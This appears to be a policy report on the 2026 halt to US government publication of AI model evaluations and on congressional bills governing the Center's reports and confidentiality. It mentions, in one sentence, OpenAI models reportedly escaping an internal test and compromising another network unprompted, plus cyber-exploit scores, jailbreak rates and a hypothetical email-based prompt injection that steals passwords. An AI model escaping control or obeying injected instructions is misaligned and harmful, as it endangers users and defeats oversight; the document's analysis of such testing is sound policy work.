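The pause is not apparent from the publication dates alone. The Center published five evaluations in the year and a half before the instruction, and three more in the nine weeks from July 17. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out eleven weeks apart, a shorter gap than the previous one. The last report on an American model had appeared in December 2024, so the instruction did not end a run of such reports.

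Several explanations could reconcile this with the Journal's story. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or only to those that developers share under agreements. It may have covered everything at first and loosened after five weeks. Or officials may approve each report separately. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. It does support a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that after June the Center kept publishing on Chinese models but published no evaluation devoted to an American one.

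The full report on GLM-5.2 still included American models for comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. These scores came out five weeks after officials reportedly stopped such publications, and they measure the ability that the executive order treats as a security matter.

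Six days later the Center was less specific. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models averaged 28.5. The American models also gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Readers can see how far Kimi K3 is behind, but not which American model is the most dangerous.

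The Center had already stopped publishing results on how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives before the June instruction. It had reported these results for DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, most recently in December 2025, but the V4 Pro report, published on May 1, included none.

The Center continued to publish guidance as before. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the uplift draft to comment, and the Center also published practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. Elsewhere in the agency, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting about AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described a new NIST program that will grade models on exclusive data. None of this work requires the Center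 to say anything about a particular company's model.

DualChem is closer to an evaluation. The data company Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with the Center, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The Center might once have published this sort of finding itself, but Scale published it, as a pattern across many models.

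### What members of Congress asked

Budd, a Republican, addressed his June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wanted the Center to keep working alongside the NSA and other agencies, and asked that the two men, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He did not ask who had given the instruction or why, and he set no deadline for a reply. Four days later he put the request more strongly in a press release titled *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

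The five Democratic senators wrote on August 3, two days after the order's deadline for the new testing process. They asked what standards the administration uses to restrict a model, what role the Center plays, and whether outside experts may take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and did not argue about whether the secrecy was justified.

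Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), asked about the halt most directly, in an August 13 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the "specific justifications" for removing the Center's two directors, deleting the web page about testing agreements, and blocking model assessments. (Khanna writes that Chris Fall, the second director, resigned in July, but also counts him among those the White House ousted.) He also asked about the security risks of Kimi K3, how the department would handle Chinese open-weight models while the Center lacked a permanent director, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He set a deadline of September 1.

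The president's own AI Action Plan supported Khanna's position on propaganda. It directed the Center to research how closely Chinese models follow party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". But that phrase gives officials a lot of discretion. It also appears in the June order's clause on sharing assessments, and neither passage specifies who should judge what is appropriate or by what standard.

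The Associated Press (AP) noted in November that Congress had asked why the reports stopped, but it mentioned no answer. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the Center. The Center kept publishing about Chinese models, which was part of what Budd wanted, but there is no sign that his letter was the reason. The September report on GLM-5.3 covered cyber capabilities, so it did not meet Khanna's request for results on propaganda.

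### The September accord and the Center's independence

On September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The five senators wrote that in one such case, in July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and compromised another organization's network without anyone telling them to.

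Six weeks later the administration still had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. If it relied on auditors hired by the companies, each auditor would be working for the company it checked. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which the Federation of American Scientists published the day before the accord, objects to this kind of arrangement. It argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have picked. "Entirely" overlooks what the Center and its British counterpart have published, but it is close to the truth for the newest American models, as far as the public can see.

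The Center would be an obvious body to do such checking, but by autumn it was ill-equipped for it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story of November 8, reported that the Center still had no permanent leader months after Fall's departure. The two former officials who described the informal reporting to the White House spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the Center.

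Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicize decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. They were warning of a risk and had no known case of tampering to cite. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, since the Center had little influence when it was further away and its findings do little good if nobody with power reads them.

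No law makes the Center independent, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its head answers to the director of NIST and the commerce secretary, who both answer to the president. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a May statement in which Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. He was describing a professional standard, which the Center's staff could follow as long as their superiors let them. Publication helped protect that standard, because a superior who wanted a different result would have had to change a document that outside experts were going to read.

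### The case for withholding

The reported worries about misuse suggest an argument along these lines:

1. The Center's tests produce information about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that attackers could not easily get for themselves.
2. A published evaluation would pass some of that information to attackers, or would reveal how the government tests models.
3. Editors cannot take out the dangerous parts and still leave a useful report.
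4. The damage would outweigh the benefits of publishing.
5. Therefore the Center should not publish its evaluations.

The argument is valid or close to it, and it is not unique to AI. The Pentagon took a similar step with its weapons testing office in August 2026. Whether the premises are true depends on what the evaluation contains.

The arguments for secrecy are most plausible for attack methods. If the Center's staff find a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that prompt is new information that malicious people could use until the developer blocks it. The two flaws that the Center found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were like this. OpenAI needed only a day to fix them, so secrecy was valuable for about that long. It could be valuable for much longer for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

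Scores are different because anyone can use a released model and find out roughly what it can do. ExploitBench is also public, so a capable attacker could run it. The Center has an advantage over an attacker because it tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its scores show what the models can do without those protections. That might help a foreign government decide which model to steal. But developers already advertise these capabilities. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyber exploits without human help. A government score of 57% makes that announcement more precise but adds little that a thief would need.

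The worry about revealing the government's tests is more substantial. AI models learn from public text, so a test that becomes public soon stops measuring anything. Scale's head of policy gave FedScoop this reason for keeping DualChem's data away from models. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could also train its model to score just below it. Developers have little reason to do this while the review is voluntary, because they can decline to take part, but they would have more reason if Congress made it compulsory.

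CAISI has shown that it can publish a test's results without publishing the test. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes results from a private set of agent hijacking attacks, 30 openly malicious cyber requests and a set of sensitive questions about biology. The report describes the cyber requests in general terms. It discloses little about the biology questions beyond their existence and the fact that the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. Readers can see the scores, but nobody can train a model on the questions. This is strong evidence against the claim that editing must either leave dangerous information in a report or make the report useless. A long series of scores could still reveal something about the questions, because a developer could adjust its model after each score and see which changes helped. Publishing less often or rounding the scores would reduce that risk.

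The Center's record after June is hard to explain only by a fear of helping attackers. It published its assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. It reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented attempts at offensive cyber operations, and that the model had completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Those findings would help an attacker looking for a capable model with few restrictions. If officials wanted above all to avoid guiding attackers, they would have held this report back and published the scores of American models, whose developers can block accounts and repair safeguards.

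One reply is that attackers would have discovered Kimi K3's abilities within days anyway, while defenders gained a warning. An American developer can fix what the Center finds, so silence gives it time to do so, but that time would be wasted on an open-weight model. This is a reasonable defense of the pattern, but it justifies a delay only until the fix is ready, not indefinite silence. It also depends on the warning being worth the risk, which is the main argument for publishing.

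Sensitive data can also be stolen from the government even if the Center publishes nothing. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems gives malicious actors a target.

### The case for publishing

Budd's main argument in the letter is that shared results are valuable to researchers and companies. Developers test their own models in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, the Center's private test of rewriting programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and the Center judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. By publishing the result of a private test, the Center corrected Z.ai's claim better than it could have with a wholly secret evaluation or a wholly public test.

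For this purpose the Center has to publish scores for named models and enough about its methods to make the scores comparable. Readers need the methods even to compare official scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in the Center's evaluation and 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI a week later, probably because the setups differed. Other governments can provide some of this information, and UK AISI published its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in July. But it would be odd for American researchers to depend on a British institute for a neutral measurement of American models.

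Users also need warnings. Budd wrote that the DeepSeek reports let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The report on GLM-5.2 is more practical. It found that the model mostly refused openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build an exploit when the request was part of a longer technical task. Someone who runs a hospital's network can act on that finding without seeing the attack prompts. The need for warnings is a reason to publish findings about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, once people can use the model or be attacked with it. This reason hardly applies to an unreleased model, which has no users to warn, and it never requires publishing instructions for an attack.

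If the government doesn't issue such warnings, competitors will. Twelve days after the Center's report on GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues wrote that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Both results may be accurate, but a buyer would want them from someone who isn't selling one of the products.

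Political pressure is the reason to publish evaluations that applies most directly to American models. Budd did not mention it, perhaps because he was writing as a Republican to a Republican administration. If the Center's findings stay secret, officials can ignore a serious weakness in a product of a company the White House favors, or restrict the model of a company it dislikes even though the Center found little wrong with it. The five senators made a similar complaint when they criticized "opaque, case-by-case restrictions", although they acknowledged that the administration may have had real security concerns.

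Publication only partly solves the problem, because officials who control it can choose what comes out. A government that reports the failings of Chinese models but not those of American models gives the public a one-sided picture, even if every report is true. The Center's reports on Chinese models do include favorable results (none of 31 public hijacking attacks ever worked on GLM-5.2), so they are not mere propaganda. But they can't show whether the Center has been free to criticize an American company since June. To judge that, the public would need basic facts about the American evaluations, none of which would help anyone hack a network: how many there were, when staff finished them, who received the results and whether the developer fixed the problems.

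| Content | Case for withholding | Case for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks and exploits | Strong until fixed, and longer for open-weight models | Weak, since users need only know that a weakness exists |
| Questions in private tests | Strong, because models could train on them | Weak, though outsiders cannot rerun the tests |
| Exact threshold for a covered model | Moderate, and stronger if review became compulsory | Moderate, since secrecy could hide unequal treatment |
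| Scores of unreleased models | Moderate, mainly until release | Weak for users before release, stronger for Congress |
| Scores of released models | Weak | Strong, for comparison and warning |
| Counts, dates, recipients and fixes | Very weak, unless few cases identify a secret | Strong, as a check on political pressure |

The two sides conflict less than the June instruction implies. Someone could accept the entire security case about exploits and test questions and still want the Center to publish scores for every American model on the day of its release. The remaining dispute is over unreleased models and the secret threshold. The public may have to wait for that information, but members of Congress can read a classified annex in the meantime and question the staff who ran the tests.

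## The AI Security and Innovation Act and its yearly report to Congress

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the Center a basis in statute for the first time and require a yearly report on it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026, nine days after the Wall Street Journal reported on the instruction to stop publishing. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The report would have to cover the Center's money, plans and staff, along with the state of AI in general, but not the Center's tests.

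### From the 2024 bill to the committee vote

Obernolte's bill follows an earlier one, H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The House Science Committee approved that bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its title is now the heading of the new bill's main section. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, the 2024 bill was meant to keep the United States ahead in research, development and evaluation of the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's stated purpose is the same except that it omits those four words.

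The House Science Committee approved the new bill by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026. It had first replaced the bill's text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, and then added three amendments by voice vote. The committee describes these three as covering standards for AI agents, research on interpreting and explaining AI models, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Members offered and withdrew four others, on child safety, money and hiring. By the committee's descriptions, none of the seven dealt with publication or the yearly report.

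In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and keep the American lead in AI. He discussed funding for the Center but not oversight of it, although the vote came barely two weeks after news that officials had silenced it.

### What the bill would set up

Clause (a) gives the secretary of commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. The Center would measure the security and economic risks of AI, support the exchange of information between companies and federal agencies, and support American leadership in the field. The secretary may study whether to move the Center to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. This study is optional, although Transformer reports that the bill "calls for"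 it. If the secretary conducts the study, two congressional committees must receive it within 30 days.

Clause (b) requires the secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, which would help the Center because it lost two directors in 2026. But the director would have no fixed term or protection against removal. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the Center from political influence. A statute would certainly make the Center harder to abolish, but it would do less to stop officials from removing a director after four days, as they did with Collin Burns, or from telling the next director not to publish anything.

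Clause (c) lists the Center's duties, most of which it already performs. The Center would test American systems and those of foreign adversaries, compare the two, and set up a process for voluntary agreements with companies outside adversary countries. It would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems the bill covers.

The Act would require the White House to include the Center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions look like a response to the Center's weak position in 2026. Transformer cites a Politico list of officials who took part when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which includes nobody from the Center.

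Under the sixth paragraph of clause (c), headed "Optional publication", the director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". A later clause requires the director to put publications through NIST's usual internal review, which should help with their quality but doesn't affect whether they are published. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated June 16, required the Center to publish its standards and guidelines, but the committee's substitute dropped that duty. The Center would now have to publish only the definition of covered systems.

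Clause (d) allows the secretary to hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Clause (g) denies the director any power to regulate. Clause (j) authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is twice the maximum the Center could receive from its 2026 appropriation, but less than a quarter of what IFP thinks it needs. The appropriations committees could still provide less, because an authorization only permits funding.

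Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove the limit of 15 experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer attributes the failure to raise the amount to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

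### The yearly report

Clause (i) requires the secretary of commerce to send a report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days after the president submits the budget. By law the budget is due on the first Monday in February, so the report would normally be due in early May. The requirement starts with fiscal year 2027, but the deadline for that report has already passed. The first report that could arrive on time is the one for fiscal year 2028, which would be due around May 2, 2027 if the president submits the budget on time.

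| Required content | What would satisfy the requirement | What the committees might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The Center's budget for the year | A figure for each program | What the previous year's money paid for |
| Consultation with other agencies | A list of agencies and subjects | Whether any agency acted on a finding |
| Goals, priorities and metrics | A description of each | How the Center performed against them |
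| International competition | A comparison of American and adversary systems | How well American safeguards work |
| Staffing gaps, with advice on recruitment | Unfilled jobs and proposed remedies | Why directors left |
| New capabilities that affect security | A general account of what AI can do or soon may | Which models the Center tested, and the results |

Much of this is about the year ahead, because the report accompanies that year's budget. For example, the secretary would have to describe the Center's metrics but would not have to report the results. If the Center measured itself by the share of serious flaws that developers fix within 30 days, the committees could read about that metric every spring without learning whether the share was 90% or 10%. And because the bill requires a description of "any" metrics, the secretary would have nothing to describe if the Center had none.

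The clause does not require a count of evaluations, an account of red-teaming or a list of voluntary agreements. NIST's deleted press release of May 2026 gave the number of evaluations and named three companies that had just signed agreements. A report could therefore meet every requirement in the bill and still contain less about the Center's testing than the press release did. One reason to leave out the count is that the Center could raise it by splitting one evaluation into three. The case for leaving out the agreements seems weaker, since the Center and the companies have already announced them.

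The last item in the table is the most promising. It covers what AI systems can do now and what the director expects them to do, focusing on what matters most to national security. How much Congress learns from it would depend on the secretary, who could include test results for named models or meet the requirement with a few pages taken from public sources. The secretary signs the report, and the bill gives the director no right to send Congress a separate version.

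The committee also narrowed one item in the report, perhaps by accident. In the June 16 draft, the paragraph on consultation covered other agencies and AI developers, whom the Center had to consult before publishing standards, and the report had to include information on all these consultations. The substitute has a separate paragraph for consultation with companies, academics and nonprofits, but the report clause refers only to the paragraph on agencies. The secretary would no longer have to give Congress information about the Center's consultations with the companies whose products it tests.

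The bill also does not specify whether the report should be unclassified or have a classified annex. This leaves the secretary free to classify the sensitive parts, without requiring the rest to be unclassified. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte also leads, has a similar report clause.

The whole section would expire five years after it became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the committees would get about five reports.

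### Confidentiality and consent

Clause (e) protects any information that a "covered entity" shares with the director for the Center's work. A covered entity is an organization that has shown it can develop or evaluate the AI systems in question, so the term includes outside testing firms as well as developers. FOIA's Exemption 3 would exempt this information from release, and the government could not make it public without the entity's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the entity's related activities.

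Exemption 4 already protects most of what a developer would want to keep private, and the Trade Secrets Act already punishes officials who leak it. The bill goes further by also protecting information that is neither a trade secret nor commercially sensitive. If a developer gave the Center an internal email showing that its own staff had skipped a safety test, lawyers could argue about whether the email is commercial information. Under the bill, the director could not release it either way, even if the public urgently needed to know.

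The argument for this protection is that the Center's staff depend on what companies choose to give them. A company that expects its disclosures to appear in a newspaper or a regulator's complaint will share less, which will make the tests worse. With the protection, the public learns less, but the government is better informed and, one hopes, products are safer.

A federal appeals court accepted much the same reasoning in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A nuclear industry group gave the commission its reports on safety incidents at power plants, on condition that the commission not release them without the group's consent. When an advocacy group requested the reports under FOIA, the court let the commission keep them confidential, partly because releasing them could have ended the cooperation. The argument is stronger for the Center because it has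 no legal power over AI developers to fall back on, as the commission had over the nuclear industry.

The Center's own record seems to weaken the argument, though. By May 2026, five developers had signed agreements without any such statute, and Anthropic had shared unprotected models and internal documents. Existing law was evidently enough for that much openness. The bill might bring more disclosure, such as the results of failed internal tests, but it is hard to say how much more.

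The need for the ban on regulatory use is clearer, because existing secrecy law doesn't stop one agency from passing a company's documents to another that could act on them. But the committee left the ban very broad. The June 16 draft included a sentence clarifying that the bill would not change any existing duty to report information to federal or state agencies, but the substitute does not. A developer could give the Center an incident report that it also owed to a state regulator, then argue that the state could no longer use it. A court might well reject that argument, but the missing sentence would have made it much harder to raise.

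#### Whether the company gets a veto

The main objection to the consent rule is that it lets the tested company decide what the public learns about the test. How serious this is depends on what counts as information "shared with or provided to" the director, and clause (e) does not mention the Center's own findings.

On a narrow reading, the protection covers only what the company handed over, such as the model and its documentation. The director could publish a jailbreak that the Center's staff discovered, or a score they calculated, because it would belong to the Center. On a broad reading, the director would need the company's consent to publish the score, because the staff could not have produced it without the access the company provided, so it reveals something about protected information.

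Other parts of the bill offer mixed evidence on whether the center may publish tests done under voluntary agreements. The permission to publish covers evaluations under paragraph (1)(C) of the list of duties, including evaluations of American developers' systems, but voluntary agreements come under paragraph (1)(B). A company's lawyer could therefore argue that Congress never gave permission to publish tests done under an agreement. However, the clause on internal review refers to publications about evaluations under the whole list, which suggests that the drafters also expected some publications about tests done under agreements.

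The narrow reading seems to me to fit ordinary English better, since people don't usually say that a test subject provided the test result.

 

Even so, a director who expected a dispute over access would probably ask for a company's consent before publishing. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes what the Center publishes can leave. Companies therefore already have some power to block publication, and the bill would give them a legal argument as well.

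Clause (e) would also affect models unequally. It would not apply to a Chinese open-weight model that the Center's staff had downloaded themselves, so the director could publish everything they found. But almost everything the Center learns about an unreleased American model depends on access from the company. The bill could therefore make permanent the imbalance in what the Center has published since June 2026.

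The argument from candor supports keeping documents, model access and the details of an attack secret. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the fact that a test took place, or a model's score once the model is on sale, because the Center can report either without companies being candid.

### One flaw, from the test to the public

Suppose the bill is law and an American developer gives the Center an unreleased AI agent under a voluntary agreement. In September 2027 the staff find that an attacker can make the agent send out its user's saved passwords by hiding instructions in an ordinary email. The attack works about half the time. The developer fixes part of the problem and releases the agent in November.

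The developer would learn more than anyone else, and sooner. The bill doesn't expressly require the Center to share its findings with the developer, but the director has a duty to "improve" security measures, and few companies would sign an agreement that kept the findings from them. The developer would not be required to finish the fix, delay the release or warn its customers.

Other agencies might learn of the flaw within days or not at all. The director must consult the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and may write to the National Security Council, but the Act does not require a warning about a particular flaw. An agency that bought the agent for its own staff could be among the last to hear. If a consumer protection agency learned of the flaw, it would have to build any case without the documents the developer had given the Center.

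The two committees would get their next regular report in May 2028, about eight months after the discovery. The secretary could cover the matter with a sentence about AI agents creating new risks to passwords. The secretary might not have to include even that, because the bill requires the report to cover new capabilities, and a weakness to hidden instructions is closer to a defect. The committees could learn everything in a confidential briefing if they knew to ask, because clause (e) restricts only what the government makes public. But the report would not give them a list of tests to ask about.

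The public would depend on the director or the developer to disclose the flaw. The director could publish the evaluation, subject to the dispute over consent, or the developer could describe the flaw in the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. Companies sometimes credit outside testers in these documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found, but none from the Center. A FOIA request would probably produce records with the developer's information removed, after a dispute about whether the Center's finding also had to be removed. Someone who bought the agent in November 2027 could easily use it for a year without hearing of the flaw.

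### Whether the public would see the report

Another law would probably make the yearly report public, although the bill itself does not require the secretary to publish it. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, passed in December 2022, covers reports that a statute requires a federal agency to submit to Congress or one of its committees. The agency must also send these reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which posts them on its free website, GovInfo. GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* gives the window for sending them to GPO as 30 to 60 days after they go to Congress.

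The Center's report would meet the definition because a statute would require it, the Commerce Department is a federal agency, and the recipients are committees of Congress. In the example above, a report sent to the committees in early May 2028 would reach the public in June or early July. If the secretary sent it late, publication would also be late, since the period starts when Congress receives the report.

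The public's right to a copy of the report depends partly on which committees receive it. The Act excludes reports that must go to the armed services, intelligence, foreign affairs or appropriations committees. The House Science and Senate Commerce Committees are not on that list. If members added the intelligence committees as recipients, a natural choice for a center that tests models for cyber and biological risks, the report would fall outside the Act and the public would lose that right.

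Who writes the report also matters. PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §7242* reprints the Act's definitions, under which "Federal agency" excludes the intelligence agencies. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency helps lead the classified testing of advanced models. Congress could order a report on that testing, but the Act would not make it public.

The Act also does not require an agency to publish anything it could withhold under FOIA. The Commerce Department could remove classified passages, and clause (e) would require it to remove company information unless the company consented. The sections on budget, goals and staffing should remain almost complete. The section on new capabilities is the most likely to lose material and the most likely to contain any test results. The public would therefore probably learn how the Center is organized, but perhaps very little about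 what it found.

### Where the bill stands

AIP's tracker lists no action on the bill after the June 25 committee vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Congress often passes smaller bills by attaching them to the annual defense authorization act, which passes almost every year. Both the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend and the 2022 law on mandated reports passed this way. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text for fiscal 2027 on December 8. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests, so its drafters were willing to include matters unrelated to defense.

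None of the nine is devoted to AI or to the Center. The title on military research and testing includes a pilot program on data security for AI systems, but none of its section headings mentions the Center. A provision on the Center could still be elsewhere, most plausibly in the last division, "Other Matters". Unless the Center's statute passes there or on its own before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, H.R. 9363 will lapse as its predecessor did, and a member will have to reintroduce it.

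## Reports on partners and audits in two other proposals

H.R. 9363 would make the commerce secretary report on the Center's money, plans and staff. Two other proposals from 2026 would require reports about people outside the government. A Senate bill would have NIST tell Congress each year what companies and researchers had contributed to the Center's work. Under a House draft, the Center would license private auditors to inspect AI developers, and would publish summaries of the auditors' findings. Neither proposal would require the Center to report the results of its own tests.

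### A yearly report on the Center's partners

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would establish the Center in law and keep it inside NIST. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on February 26 with another Republican and two Democrats. The Center's mission under the bill would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

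Within 180 days, NIST's director would have to set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups to support the Center. (NIST formed a similar one in 2024, with more than 200 members.) The director would consult the new consortium at least once a quarter and send the Senate Commerce and House Science Committees a yearly report "summarizing the contributions" of its members.

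The bill does not define a contribution, which could be a set of test questions, staff time, computing power or early access to a model. A good report would name each member and the project it helped with, so that Congress could look for conflicts of interest. If a developer supplied the problems for one of the Center's hacking tests and its next model then got the best score, a committee that knew where the problems came from could ask whether the model had been trained on them. But NIST could also satisfy the requirement with a list of workshops and a few paragraphs thanking members. The bill does not require the report to cover what the Center did with the contributions or what it found.

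Section 105 requires one progress report, due within a year of enactment, on a separate program of "testbeds" (facilities for testing AI systems) that NIST and the Department of Energy would run together. The report must describe the agreements under which NIST and others pay the department for its laboratories' resources, including schedules, planned results and total amounts. The two agencies also have a year to set up the program, so the report could be due on the day the program starts.

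The agencies would have to evaluate the testbeds within three years of the start. The program's priorities include AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own and systems that could help someone build a biological weapon. The evaluation would measure only how well the program had encouraged collaboration and the use of AI, so the agencies could report success to Congress without describing any dangerous capabilities they had found.

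The bill also assigns work to GAO, Congress's auditor, but none of it concerns the quality of the Center's tests. GAO would report within a year on federal rules that hold back AI innovation, and would study whether government prize competitions work. The report on rules must consider voluntary standards that the government helped write, so GAO might comment on the Center's guidance, though mainly as a possible burden on companies. A committee could still ask GAO to audit the tests, as it can now.

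The inspectors general's audits would be more useful for the Center's independence. The bill uses the term "temporary fellow" for anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow starts work on AI, the fellow and the head of the agency must certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions", the decisions that only officials may make. Each year the agency's inspector general would count the fellows, find out who pays them and what they do, and check the certifications. If an AI company was paying someone who helped test its model, this audit should reveal it. The inspector general would not have to assess the quality of the test.

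### Who could check the work

Under S. 3952, a company that gives the Center information decides what is confidential. It does not have to give a reason, and nobody reviews the decision. FOIA would then exempt whatever the company had labeled confidential. A judge can now test a company's claim to secrecy under Exemption 4, but under the bill could ask little more than whether the company had applied the label.

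The bill also allows only the company and the Center access to the labeled material. Read literally, the clause would exclude congressional committees, GAO, the Commerce Department's inspector general, and the evaluators from other agencies who may take part in tests under the agreements of May 2026. The drafters probably wanted to prevent leaks and may not have thought about auditors, but the clause contains no exception for them.

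Other laws would probably give auditors access to records covered by the confidentiality clause in S. 3952. The inspector general has the strongest claim. Since 2016, inspectors general have had a right to their agencies' records despite any other statute, unless that statute expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. The confidentiality clause does not mention them. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, unless a statute specifically exempts them from disclosure to the comptroller general, who heads GAO. S. 3952 contains no such exemption, so GAO would probably win, although the Commerce Department could delay its access.

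Congress would have a decent argument too. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a congressional subcommittee a company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, although a statute barred the commission from making trade secrets public. The court did not treat giving information to Congress as publishing it. But S. 3952 limits access as well as publication, so a reluctant official would have a better excuse for refusing than the commission had. A committee with a subpoena would probably get the material eventually, though perhaps after the developer had replaced the model.

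The delay matters because an auditor can check only part of an evaluation without the company's material. Suppose the Center finds that a model refused 95% of dangerous biology requests. An auditor could use the Center's records to check the arithmetic and whether staff had followed their test plan. But the auditor would need the company's version records, which the company may have labeled confidential, to check whether it had submitted the same version that it later sold. A sentence preserving access for Congress, GAO and the inspector general would remove the doubt without exposing anything to the public.

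S. 3952 has one advantage over H.R. 9363 in that it lets NIST's director give "aggregated, deidentified information" to contributors, other agencies and the public without asking for a company's consent. The director could therefore publish how many serious flaws the Center found in a year and what share the developers fixed. But the bill leaves this to the director's judgment, so the director could also publish nothing. People outside the Center could not verify any published totals, because the records behind them would stay closed.

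The confidentiality rules could weaken the report on the consortium. If a member labeled the details of its contribution confidential, NIST might decide it could give Congress only a total. That would defeat the report's main purpose, which is to show who is helping the Center and how.

### Private auditors and public summaries

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). DLA Piper's legal analysis, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), notes that the draft borrows text from S. 3952. The draft repeats many of the Center's duties from the Senate bill, but its section on the Center leaves out the consortium and the yearly report on the consortium's members.

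The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Center the new job of licensing "independent verification organizations", private auditors that would inspect "large frontier developers". These developers are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have to write and publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping someone build a weapon.

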